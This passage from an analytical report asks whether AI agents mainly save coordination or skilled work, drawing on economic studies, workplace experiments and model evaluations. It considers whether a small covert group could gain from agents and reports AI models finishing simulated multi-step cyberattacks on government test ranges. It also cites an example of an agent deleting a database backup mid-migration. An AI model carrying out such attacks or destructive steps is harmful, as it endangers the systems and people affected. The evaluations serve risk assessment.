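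The result for coordination contrasts with the historian Alfred Chandler's well-known argument that, in the nineteenth century, the telegraph and similar technologies made large, integrated firms possible by helping managers to coordinate them. Baker and Hubbard think they found the opposite because they separated coordination from monitoring, which studies of organisations rarely do. In an earlier paper, *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2000), they found that on-board computers also made drivers less likely to own their trucks, and suggested that better monitoring may lead to larger firms. An AI agent that reschedules work and also records who did what would combine the two effects.

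### Getting an answer and asking for one

Coordination also involves more than one cost. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) tested two predictions of Garicano's model, that people settle more themselves when they can easily get knowledge and pass more decisions up when they can easily ask. Its examples are nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, and ambassadors, who lost most of their powers once they could easily ask their government for instructions.

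Researchers interviewed plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries, and matched the answers to a commercial database of the technology each firm used. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a firm's records of orders, stocks, production and staff, makes information easier for managers to find. Computer-aided design and manufacturing does something similar for production workers. Intranets, which are firms' internal computer networks, make it easier to ask someone else.

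Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring, new products and marketing in firms with ERP, and less in firms with intranets. Each difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. In firms with computer-aided design and manufacturing, workers had more control over their tasks and pace, and plant managers had more direct reports. Intranets seemed to reduce workers' control, but this estimate was not statistically significant. The number of computers per worker was not clearly related to managers' independence, as one would expect if computers' opposing effects cancel out.

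Bloom and colleagues considered whether easier coordination between plants could explain the pattern. If ERP and intranets both helped plant managers settle matters among themselves, both should have made managers more independent, but intranets made them less so. Nor were the effects stronger where coordination should matter more, such as in multinationals or firms active in several industries. These findings are evidence against an explanation based on coordination in the narrow sense Bloom and colleagues use, which is aligning the work of separate units. Intranets did reduce coordination costs in the wider sense, which includes passing a problem up to head office and waiting for an answer.

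The data cover a single point in time, so managers who were already independent may have been the ones who wanted ERP. To check, Bloom and colleagues predicted ERP adoption from each firm's distance to Walldorf, the German home of SAP, the leading ERP supplier. Firms twice as far away were about 24 percent less likely to have ERP. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. Both checks supported the main results, although Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that distance and prices predicted adoption less well than hoped.

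### Who gained from an early network

The risk of misuse depends on who gains from easier coordination, as well as how much they gain. The closest precedent is BITNET, an academic network that offered e-mail, mailing lists and file transfer. It linked three universities in 1981 and 365 in the United States by 1990. Universities joined at different times, so researchers can compare those that had access with those that didn't yet. The heads of computing centres, rather than scientists, usually decided when to join, which makes it less likely that a university joined because its research was already expanding quickly.

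Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied how often 270 American universities collaborated on papers in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Once both universities in a pair had BITNET, collaboration between them rose by 40 to 50 percent compared with other pairs.

Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal tiers by research funding and found that the middle tier gained most, largely by working more with the top tier. The effect was greatest for universities close to each other, even though e-mail saves more when people are far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that e-mail worked best for people who could also meet. Tacit knowledge could be one reason, since colleagues who meet can show each other how they work.

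Agrawal and Goldfarb think BITNET helped researchers split projects into specialised parts. For example, a well-funded laboratory could run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to another university for analysis. But their data cover only who published together, and they accept that other explanations are possible, such as easier monitoring of partners. The number of papers in the seven journals did not grow steadily, so the study found a shift towards joint work rather than an increase in research.

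Two studies of other fields also found that people outside the main centres gained most. *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* covered 3,114 life scientists over 25 years. Women and scientists at less prestigious institutions gained more output and more new co-authors from BITNET than men and scientists at elite institutions did. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that after universities joined BITNET, their patents rose by about 0.3 a year for every 100,000 people living nearby. Universities outside urban areas accounted for the whole increase, and patenting rose most among teams that had not worked together before.

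Inventors at companies, who had no access to BITNET, did not patent more, so a general boom around these universities is unlikely to explain the extra patents. But Wernsdorf and colleagues found that the average university patent received fewer citations after BITNET arrived, and that the extra patents may have been less novel. They contrast their result with a 2012 study by Chris Forman and Nicolas van Zeebroeck, which found that basic internet access had no effect on the productivity of inventors in firms. One possible reason for the difference is that BITNET reduced communication costs by more than basic internet access, which came later, did.

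Easier communication did not always bring different kinds of expertise together. *Communication costs in science* (2024) examined NSFNET, another academic network. Citations per paper rose by more than 10 percent after an institution connected, mainly because of middle- and top-tier institutions. Citations within fields became more common, but citations between fields declined. Citations are only a rough guide to how people work together, but if easier communication mainly helped people combine many skills, one would expect citations between fields to rise.

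These studies covered only trained researchers, so they can't show how a network affects novices. The nearest substitute is Agrawal and Goldfarb's comparison of university tiers, in which the middle tier gained the most, not the bottom. Cheaper communication seems to have most helped people who already had something to offer a collaborator.

### Why the gains took years

In trucking, the gains came late. Hubbard found no clear improvement in 1992, four or five years after on-board computers first went on sale. The average gain later rose, which suggests a delay between buying a system and benefiting from it. If firms had equipped their most suitable trucks first and benefited at once, the average gain should have been highest at the start and then fallen.

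Interviews with people in the industry suggested two reasons for the delay. Dispatching software improved during the 1990s, for instance by showing trucks on a map instead of in lines of text. Dispatchers and firms also had to learn how to use the new information. Hubbard cites a trade journalist who reported in 1993 that fleets had first accepted the systems as a substitute for phone calls, and that some were only beginning to use the data to match trucks with loads.

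Ownership also took time to change. Between 1987 and 1992, the opposing effects of monitoring and coordination appeared only for long hauls, but between 1992 and 1997 they appeared for hauls of every length. Baker and Hubbard note that this fits a common suspicion that organisations change later than their technology, even when the two work best together.

The best-known evidence that computers and reorganisation work best together comes from a 2002 study of American firms by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt. They found that computers were more productive in firms that also reorganised work and introduced new products and services. On this account, a firm that buys computers and changes nothing else should gain little, and the gains take years because reorganising takes years. But as Bloom and colleagues point out, studies of this kind usually take a firm's organisation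 as given. A well-run firm might both reorganise and make good use of its computers, without one causing the other.

The evidence for a delay is therefore stronger than the evidence for what caused it. In trucking, software improved and firms gained practice and reorganised, all within the same few years, and Hubbard's data can't show how much each change contributed.

### How far the analogy with agents holds

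The truck systems showed dispatchers where the trucks were, but one person still chose each load and another drove it. BITNET carried data between researchers, who still did the research. AI agents can both carry information between steps and do the steps themselves, so some of the earlier findings apply to agents better than others.

In the trucking studies, Hubbard could measure the value of coordination because both kinds of computer monitored drivers but only one helped dispatchers. A study of agents could use the same design by comparing two versions of an agent that are equally good at each step, only one of which can see the rest of the project.

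The pattern of the gains probably carries over to AI agents too. About three-quarters of the benefit in trucking came from long hauls with ordinary trailers, where the next load is often uncertain and the truck is far away. Hubbard found weaker evidence of gains for trucks on contracts, which usually cover a series of recurring hauls. If agents reduce coordination costs for similar reasons, they should help most when plans change and information is scattered. A test that fixes the plan in advance would then understate their value.

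The size of the gain in trucking does not carry over to AI agents. Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* quotes Hubbard as seeing dispatchers' work "as a metaphor" for managers' decisions about resources. The comparison works well for scheduling. But a truck's position means the same thing to everyone who reads it, while a half-finished analysis has to be explained to the next person. Agents could save more than the truck systems did, because explaining takes so much time, or less, because they can get the explanation wrong and someone has to check it.

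The findings on who gains are the least reliable guide to the effects of agents. BITNET's users relied on their own training, but an agent may supply a skill that its user lacks. Untrained people might therefore gain more from agents than the lowest tier of universities gained from BITNET. But BITNET could also connect researchers with partners who had equipment such as a laser or a robot, which an agent doesn't provide.

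Computer-aided design and manufacturing falls between the older tools and agents, because it helped workers with the steps themselves. Workers with this technology controlled more of their own work, and their managers could supervise more people. Bloom and colleagues note that pure automation should leave workers controlling less of their work, because machines take over tasks that workers used to do. Agents could have either effect, depending on whether people use them to take on new kinds of work or to hand over work they already do.

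### Would a small covert group face the same delays?

These studies cover firms and universities that operated openly, so any conclusion about a covert group has to start from the likely causes of the delay. One of these, reorganisation, should be much less of an obstacle for a small new group. For trucking firms, it could mean changing who owned the trucks, what drivers did and which carriers they hired. Four people who start a project with agents have no departments or old contracts to change, and can divide the work around the agents from the first day.

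A new group can also start with software that earlier users have helped to improve. A trucking firm that bought its first system in 1997 could get the map displays immediately, while the earliest buyers had waited years for them. Similarly, a group that starts using agents after ordinary businesses have found out which tools work should be able to use those tools immediately.

A covert group could take longer to learn to use the tools. A dispatcher assigns trucks all day and soon finds out which choices worked. A group with a single secret project gets much less feedback, and it can't openly ask for advice or hire experienced people. But its members could practise on harmless projects or learn at their ordinary jobs, and what they learned about planning and checking an agent's work would partly transfer. The five-year delay in trucking is therefore weak evidence that a small group would need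 about five years.

Secrecy would do more to limit gains that depend on other people, such as suppliers or partners. BITNET's gains came largely from new partnerships, and each new partner could expose a group working in secret. An agent that only made it easier to find and work with partners would be of limited use to such a group. An agent that could do a partner's share of the work would help much more, but that help would come from the agent's skill at the work itself as well as from easier coordination.

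## What workplace studies show AI saving: skilled work or coordination

AI can save people skilled work as well as coordination, so a workplace study is evidence about the coordination hypothesis only if it shows which of the two the AI saved. The hypothesis is also about agents, while most of the randomised experiments tested assistants, which summarise a thread, answer a question or suggest code when a person asks. Agents spread among programmers only in 2025, and most of the evidence on them comes from usage records.

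### Shorter email, equally long meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that summarises email chains, drafts replies and writes up meetings. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. For six months, Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents, but not what they wrote.

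Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and regular use cut it by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. Regular users replied to about as many conversations as before and took no longer to reply. Dillon and colleagues call email a "communication overhead cost" that supports people's main work. If emails are a fair proxy for hand-offs, regular users made about as many as before but spent less time on each.

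Time in video meetings stayed at about five hours a week, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues favor the explanation that people can change how they handle their inbox alone but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Meetings may instead have become more useful, so that people did more in them and used up the time saved. The records fit the first explanation better, because time in recurring meetings didn't change, but people with Copilot became slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they can decide for themselves.

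A team might need to adopt AI together before its meetings change. The median worker with Copilot had only about one close colleague who also had it. The effects were not clearly larger for workers with more such colleagues, but even in that group only 37 percent of close colleagues had access. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit that depends on the whole team having access.

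The results for documents fit the coordination hypothesis better. Regular users finished documents with several authors in about nine days on average instead of twelve, while documents they wrote alone took as long as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text. If so, the assistant saved more time on integrating colleagues' work than on writing. These estimates are imprecise, though, because fewer than half of the workers used Word regularly.

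### One person with an assistant and two people without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Karim Lakhani and colleagues, found that individuals with AI can match teams. In mid-2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day online developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Judges who didn't know who had used AI scored the proposals. The table shows each group's average quality, in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI.

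| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The assistant also made the two professions' proposals more alike. Among people working alone without it, technical staff proposed mostly technical ideas and commercial staff mostly commercial ones. With it, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

AI raised quality by 0.37 for people working alone and by only 0.15 for pairs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that roughly 40 percent of the individuals' gain came from help that pairs also get, and 60 percent from the AI taking over some of a colleague's role. They call this split indicative, and it is very uncertain because the gain for pairs was not statistically significant. The true gain for pairs could be close to zero or much higher than 0.15.

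An assistant that supplies a colleague's expertise could account for the whole 60 percent, so even a precise split would not measure coordination. Other results from the experiment suggest that AI was supplying expertise. People who rarely developed new products gained almost nothing from working in pairs without AI, but working alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs in which at least one member regularly developed new products. The gap between professions also narrowed among people working alone with AI, so better communication between departments can't explain that change.

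AI may have helped the members of a pair combine what they knew. Without AI, pairs tended to produce either technical or commercial proposals, probably depending on which member dominated. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix, though the difference was moderate.

The experiment left out many of the usual difficulties of coordination. Managers at Procter & Gamble had complained that it was hard to find a time when both departments could meet, but the researchers put each pair in a call and set aside the day for them. Nobody had to wait for approval or redo work weeks later. In an ordinary company, one person with AI would avoid these problems and so could look better than in this test.

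However, pairs without AI were better at judging their own ideas. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for those using AI, whether alone or in pairs. Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than individuals without it to produce a proposal in the top tenth. One person with AI matched the average quality of a pair without it, but the task ended before anyone had to build the product.

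### What code assistants did to project management

AI assistants help programmers with individual steps. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that a tool suggesting code as they typed raised completed tasks by 26 percent, with a standard error of about 10 points. The benefit may depend on whether programmers can judge the suggestions. An analysis of 30 million code contributions, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

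Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues studied how an AI tool changed what developers do in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024). *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises the two-year study as finding that developers shifted towards coding and away from project management, and from collaborative to independent work.

This could be a saving in coordination, since a developer who needs less help from others has less to coordinate. But the developer may instead find coding more rewarding and leave the project management undone or to somebody else. Telling these apart would require adding up the coordination time of everyone on the project, because the total can rise while one person's share falls. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a study by Song, Agarwal and Wen of the same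 kind of assistant in open-source projects found signs of extra coordination overhead.

### Working with an agent takes more messages

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make online ads for a think tank's report. The agent could send messages, edit the text and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the ads.

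People working with an agent made 50 percent more ads per worker than people in human pairs. Since a pair has two workers, it still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an agent. By this measure, the agent added about half as much output as a human partner.

People working with an agent sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs and made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the ad text. A larger share of their messages contained suggestions, instructions and plans, and a smaller share was social. They were doing less of the work themselves and directing more of it. If the agent had mainly removed coordination, they should have spent less effort on communicating and more on the ads. Each message may have taken less effort, since an agent doesn't need tact or a fair share of the work, but the message count doesn't measure effort.

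The agent's help also varied by step. People with an agent produced better text than human pairs did, but worse images. When Ju and Aral ran the ads on the social network X, with almost five million impressions, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. We would expect the difference between text and images if the agent's skill at each step mattered a great deal.

### Agents and work outside one's own occupation

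The most direct evidence that agents let one person cover several specialties comes from the AI company Perplexity's study of its own products. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses internal data to compare Perplexity's assistant, Search, with its agent, Computer, in sessions where the same person gave both almost the same request. On these matched tasks, Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search.

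People's requests to Computer also fell outside their main occupation more often than their requests to Search did. They drew on more kinds of expertise and more often combined several interdependent subtasks. About 23 percent of requests to Computer included a kind of work that did not appear in the same users' requests to Search. In his account of the study, Yang says agents let people take on work that would otherwise need specialists, "potentially reducing coordination costs".

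The combined requests matter most for the coordination hypothesis. A person using Search has to split up the project, ask about each part and put the answers together, while Computer does much of this itself. Computer also saves hand-offs if the user would otherwise have gone to a specialist.

But a request doesn't show that a project was finished or that the agent replaced a specialist. A marketing manager who asks an agent for a contract may still send it to a lawyer, or may never have planned to hire one. Yang and colleagues inferred each user's occupation from the most common topic of their requests, and used a language model for much of the classification. The data also cover only the product's first three months, when its users were mostly enthusiasts. Yang says data from firms would be needed to find out whether agents change the structure of teams.

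The study's estimates of time saved are mainly about labour. On matched tasks, Computer reduced the estimated time from 269 to 36 minutes. The researchers didn't time people doing the tasks by hand, but classified the agent's actions and estimated how long an experienced person would need for those that Search doesn't do. The 36 minutes match the agent's 26 minutes of work plus the 10 minutes of supervision that the researchers assumed. The calculation leaves out time spent explaining a task to a colleague and waiting for an answer, so the 87 percent saving can't show whether agents reduce those costs. Yang thinks that before agents, the binding constraint was people's capacity to carry out the work, which is closer to the cheap-labour account.

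Agents also need some coordination of their own. Computer paused to ask for approval or information in 38 percent of sessions, compared with 0.8 percent for Search. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has made possible for developers, 12 percent of developers' responses described new work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. Another 45 percent described familiar work done faster, and 37 percent described work that had been out of reach because developers lacked the skill or time or it wasn't worth the effort. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, suggests that jobs may increasingly consist of directing agents and integrating what they produce.

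### Much more code, slightly more software

If agents mainly cut coordination costs, finished projects should increase by more than the output of single steps. In software so far, the output of single steps has increased by more. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers save changes as commits, submit them for approval in pull requests and publish new versions of the software as releases. The researchers compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many developers in a current comparison group might have been using AI privately.

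Commits rose by about 40 percent and releases by 10 percent with an assistant that completes code. Agents that work alongside the developer raised pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent. The next table shows the combined effect of adopting these tools together with agents that work unattended.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
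| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit to users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Suppose, as an illustration, that the two inputs have equal shares of a stage's cost. Its output is then

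Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the incoming work, H is human effort, and all three are multiples of their starting levels. If the incoming work rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. With unlimited incoming work, it would rise by 26 percent.

The biggest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes between writing lines of code and saving commits, usually before anyone else is involved, so it is weak evidence that coordination between people is the human effort in short supply. AI may simply write longer code, or developers may discard much of it. Only the later drop, from 2.5 for pull requests to 1.3 for releases, plausibly has much to do with colleagues. But testing the software and deciding whether it is ready also take skill, even in a one-person project, and developers may put more changes into each release. Comparing developers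 who work alone with those in teams would help. If releases lag just as far behind for people working alone, the main obstacle isn't coordination between people.

### Reviewers fall behind

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. He and colleagues analysed the records of 802 developers there. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. AI adoption accounted for between about a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.1-fold increase, depending on how much of the rise shared by all developers came from AI.

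The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this largely by giving reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

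Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than the same developers' other changes of similar size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come more from waiting than from extra repairs.

The study supports both sides, since review is a coordination cost. People's limited time for review held back the gains from AI-written code, which suggests that agents sped up the individual steps more than the coordination. But AI then took over much of the review, and the company reached its target. If the company had required human review of every change, it would probably have gained less.

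Whether AI made review more efficient or the company just did less of it depends on how many mistakes got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals don't capture code that works but will be hard to maintain. Human review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and an automated check doesn't replace that.

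Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for pull requests with AI use. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active users may explain it. Among "fleet operators", the human review rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent before agents arrived. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people who did not own the code submitted about two-thirds of the pull requests that a person and AI wrote together, and that most of these joint pull requests closed without an explicit review.

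Using AI to avoid handing work to a specialist can also lead to a harder hand-off later. Scientific American reports that engineers sometimes have to help colleagues who have built incomplete software with AI, and that poor AI-written submissions take up open-source developers' time.

### Which hand-offs disappear

The coordination hypothesis could still be true despite stalled releases and overloaded reviewers, because these studies count only the hand-offs that remain. If a designer uses an agent to build a working app that once needed a programmer, the hand-off between them disappears, and a study of code review doesn't measure that saving. The broader requests in the Perplexity data could reflect many such savings. So could the Procter & Gamble result, if one person with AI can do work that a company would otherwise give to two departments.

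But in these examples, AI removes the hand-off by supplying a missing skill. The clearest savings on coordination itself are smaller, and come from AI assistants that help with email and perhaps shared documents. Where people still have to agree, as in meetings and approvals, the gains so far are small or come from people checking less.

This evidence fits a mix of savings in skilled work and coordination better than the claim that AI mainly cuts coordination costs. None of these studies varied coordination while holding skill fixed, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger. The Perplexity and company data also end in spring 2026, and agents have improved since then. Better agents could shorten the review queue by reviewing more reliably, or lengthen it by writing even more code.

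Gains in established firms may also be a poor guide to gains in a small new project. In the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12 percent and not statistically significant. Newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. A few people starting from scratch would have no old code to work with and no review queue, but they would also have fewer people to notice mistakes.

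## How models do on single steps and on whole projects

Researchers who test models without people have more control than those who study workplaces. They can give a model one prepared step, then a whole project, and compare its scores. If agents have become much better at integration, their success on whole projects should have risen by more than their single-step scores imply.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on both single steps and whole projects in cybersecurity, and its results go back far enough to show a trend.

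### Security puzzles and simulated networks

AISI tests models on isolated tasks with puzzles in which they have to find a weakness in a prepared system, usually to retrieve a hidden "flag". The easiest puzzles suit people with a technical background but little security experience, while expert puzzles typically require more than ten years of security experience. To test models on whole projects, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is weakly protected, nobody defends it, and the model starts with access to it.

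*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o finished an average of 1.7 out of 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished 9.8. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

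In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on apprentice-level puzzles also rose, from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. In the next table, the dates for the range are the models' release dates.

| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
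| Apprentice-level puzzles | Just over 10% (early 2024) | Over 85% (April 2026) |
| Expert-level puzzles | None (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) |
| Average steps on the range, 10 million tokens | 1.7 (August 2024) | 9.8 (February 2026) |
| Average steps on the range, 100 million tokens | 16 (February 2026) | 22 (April 2026) |
| Complete attacks, 100 million tokens | 0 of 10 (February 2026) | 3 of 10 (April 2026) |

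Comparing scores across the two budgets would exaggerate the progress between models. Opus 4.6 finished 9.8 steps with the smaller budget and 16 with the larger one, so about half of the difference between 9.8 and Mythos Preview's 22 comes from letting the model work for longer.

Until early 2026, the two kinds of score rose at a similar pace. The average number of steps completed on the range grew about sixfold in 18 months, and success on apprentice-level puzzles grew almost fivefold over a similar period. The scores then diverged. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that several other models did about as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles, but on the range Mythos Preview got six steps further than the next best model, Opus 4.6.

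This looks like a gain in integration, but the puzzles were becoming too easy to show further gains in skill, which only the ranges could still show. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved nearly all of the longest puzzles in AISI's collection. The newer Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The best models of February had averaged fewer than 2 of the second range's 7 steps.

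Step counts are also a rough measure of progress because the steps differ in size. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours it then thought the whole range required. The remaining steps were therefore longer on average, and each further step that a newer model completes may take more skill than the ones before it.

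### How small gains in skill lengthen a task

In the example of the 20-step app, a small gain on each step multiplied into a large gain on the whole project. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how such gains affect the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. If we want it to succeed with probability s, we can set p^H = s and solve for the longest task it can do:

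H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 steps | About 2 steps |
| 95% | About 14 steps | About 4 steps |
| 99% | About 69 steps | About 22 steps |
| 99.9% | About 693 steps | About 223 steps |

When a model's success rate on each step is close to 100 percent, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the longest task it can complete ten times as long, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

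The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the success rate per step on The Last Ones. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, a model with success rate p per step would finish an average of p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p) steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which implies about 97.6 percent. A gain of just over two percentage points per step could therefore explain most of the apparent breakthrough. At 97.6 percent, Mythos Preview would be expected to finish the whole range in about 46 percent of attempts. It finished 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

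AISI could easily miss a difference this small with its puzzles. In 2026 it compared several models on 70 puzzles, giving each model five attempts per puzzle. Two equally skilled models that solve 80 percent of such puzzles would typically differ by two or three percentage points by chance, even if each model's 350 attempts were independent.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people, instead of by its number of steps. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability. In 2025, METR found that the horizon at 50 percent success was doubling about every seven months. AISI calculates from METR's later results that the horizon at 80 percent success has doubled about every four months since late 2024. As of February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon on its own security puzzles was doubling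 every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

In a 2025 essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple reading of METR's results. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays:

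success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the horizon at 50 percent. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a two-hour task 25 percent of the time and reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 19 minutes.

On Ord's reading, agents manage longer tasks simply because they fail less often per minute, and his formula has no separate term for integration. But an agent could achieve a low, constant failure rate by making fewer mistakes, or by making as many and correcting more of them before they matter. Ord noticed that people's success fell more slowly with task length than a constant rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier failures. Better recovery in agents would count as integration even if the curve of their success against task length kept the same shape.

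### When one step affects the next

The formula's weakest assumption is that steps don't affect each other. To test it, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words, then sent it one word at a time and asked for the running total. The words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry out the plan.

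All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its attempts. With a steady accuracy of 99 percent per step, it would have taken about 69 steps for half of its attempts to contain a mistake. Models were also much more accurate at only looking up numbers or only adding them than at doing both together.

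To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Accuracy at step 100 was somewhat below its starting level even when the record was flawless, and it fell further as the record contained more mistakes. Earlier mistakes also lowered the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reason before they answer. Those reasoning models could also work through far more steps in one response, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

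Keeping a running total is a very simple form of integration, since the model only has to carry one piece of information from step to step. Larger models kept the total correct for longer than smaller models that scored nearly the same on the first step. The experiment shows that testing a step in isolation can miss a difference on the whole task, as the coordination hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that models have improved mainly at integration, because first-step scores were so close to 100% that a difference of a fraction of a percent in single-step skill would be hard to detect.

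Real projects also need planning. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in controlled ways, such as by inserting extra steps or joining short tasks. As tasks grew longer, planning mistakes and forgotten information came to account for most of the failures. Actions that are correct by themselves can be disastrous in the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data.

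A language model labeled these failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 attempts. The experts agreed less well with each other, so it isn't always clear whether a failure comes from bad planning or from a bad step. Still, if the mix of failures changes with task length, a single error rate can't describe both short and long tasks. A model with excellent step scores could do much worse on a long project than the formula predicts, and a later model could then improve a great deal just by planning better.

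### Comparing the whole with the product of the steps

These results suggest a direct test of integration. A researcher would list the steps of a project and give the model each one many times, always from a correct starting point. Multiplying the success rates gives the success rate expected on the whole project from skill at single steps alone. The researcher would then have the same model attempt the whole project and divide its actual success rate by the expected rate. The test is whether this ratio rises from one generation of models to the next.

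In an example with invented numbers, a project has ten steps. An older model succeeds at 90 percent of steps and a newer one at 95 percent.

| | Product of the steps | Actual success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35% | 20% | 0.57 |
| Newer model | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Improvement | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

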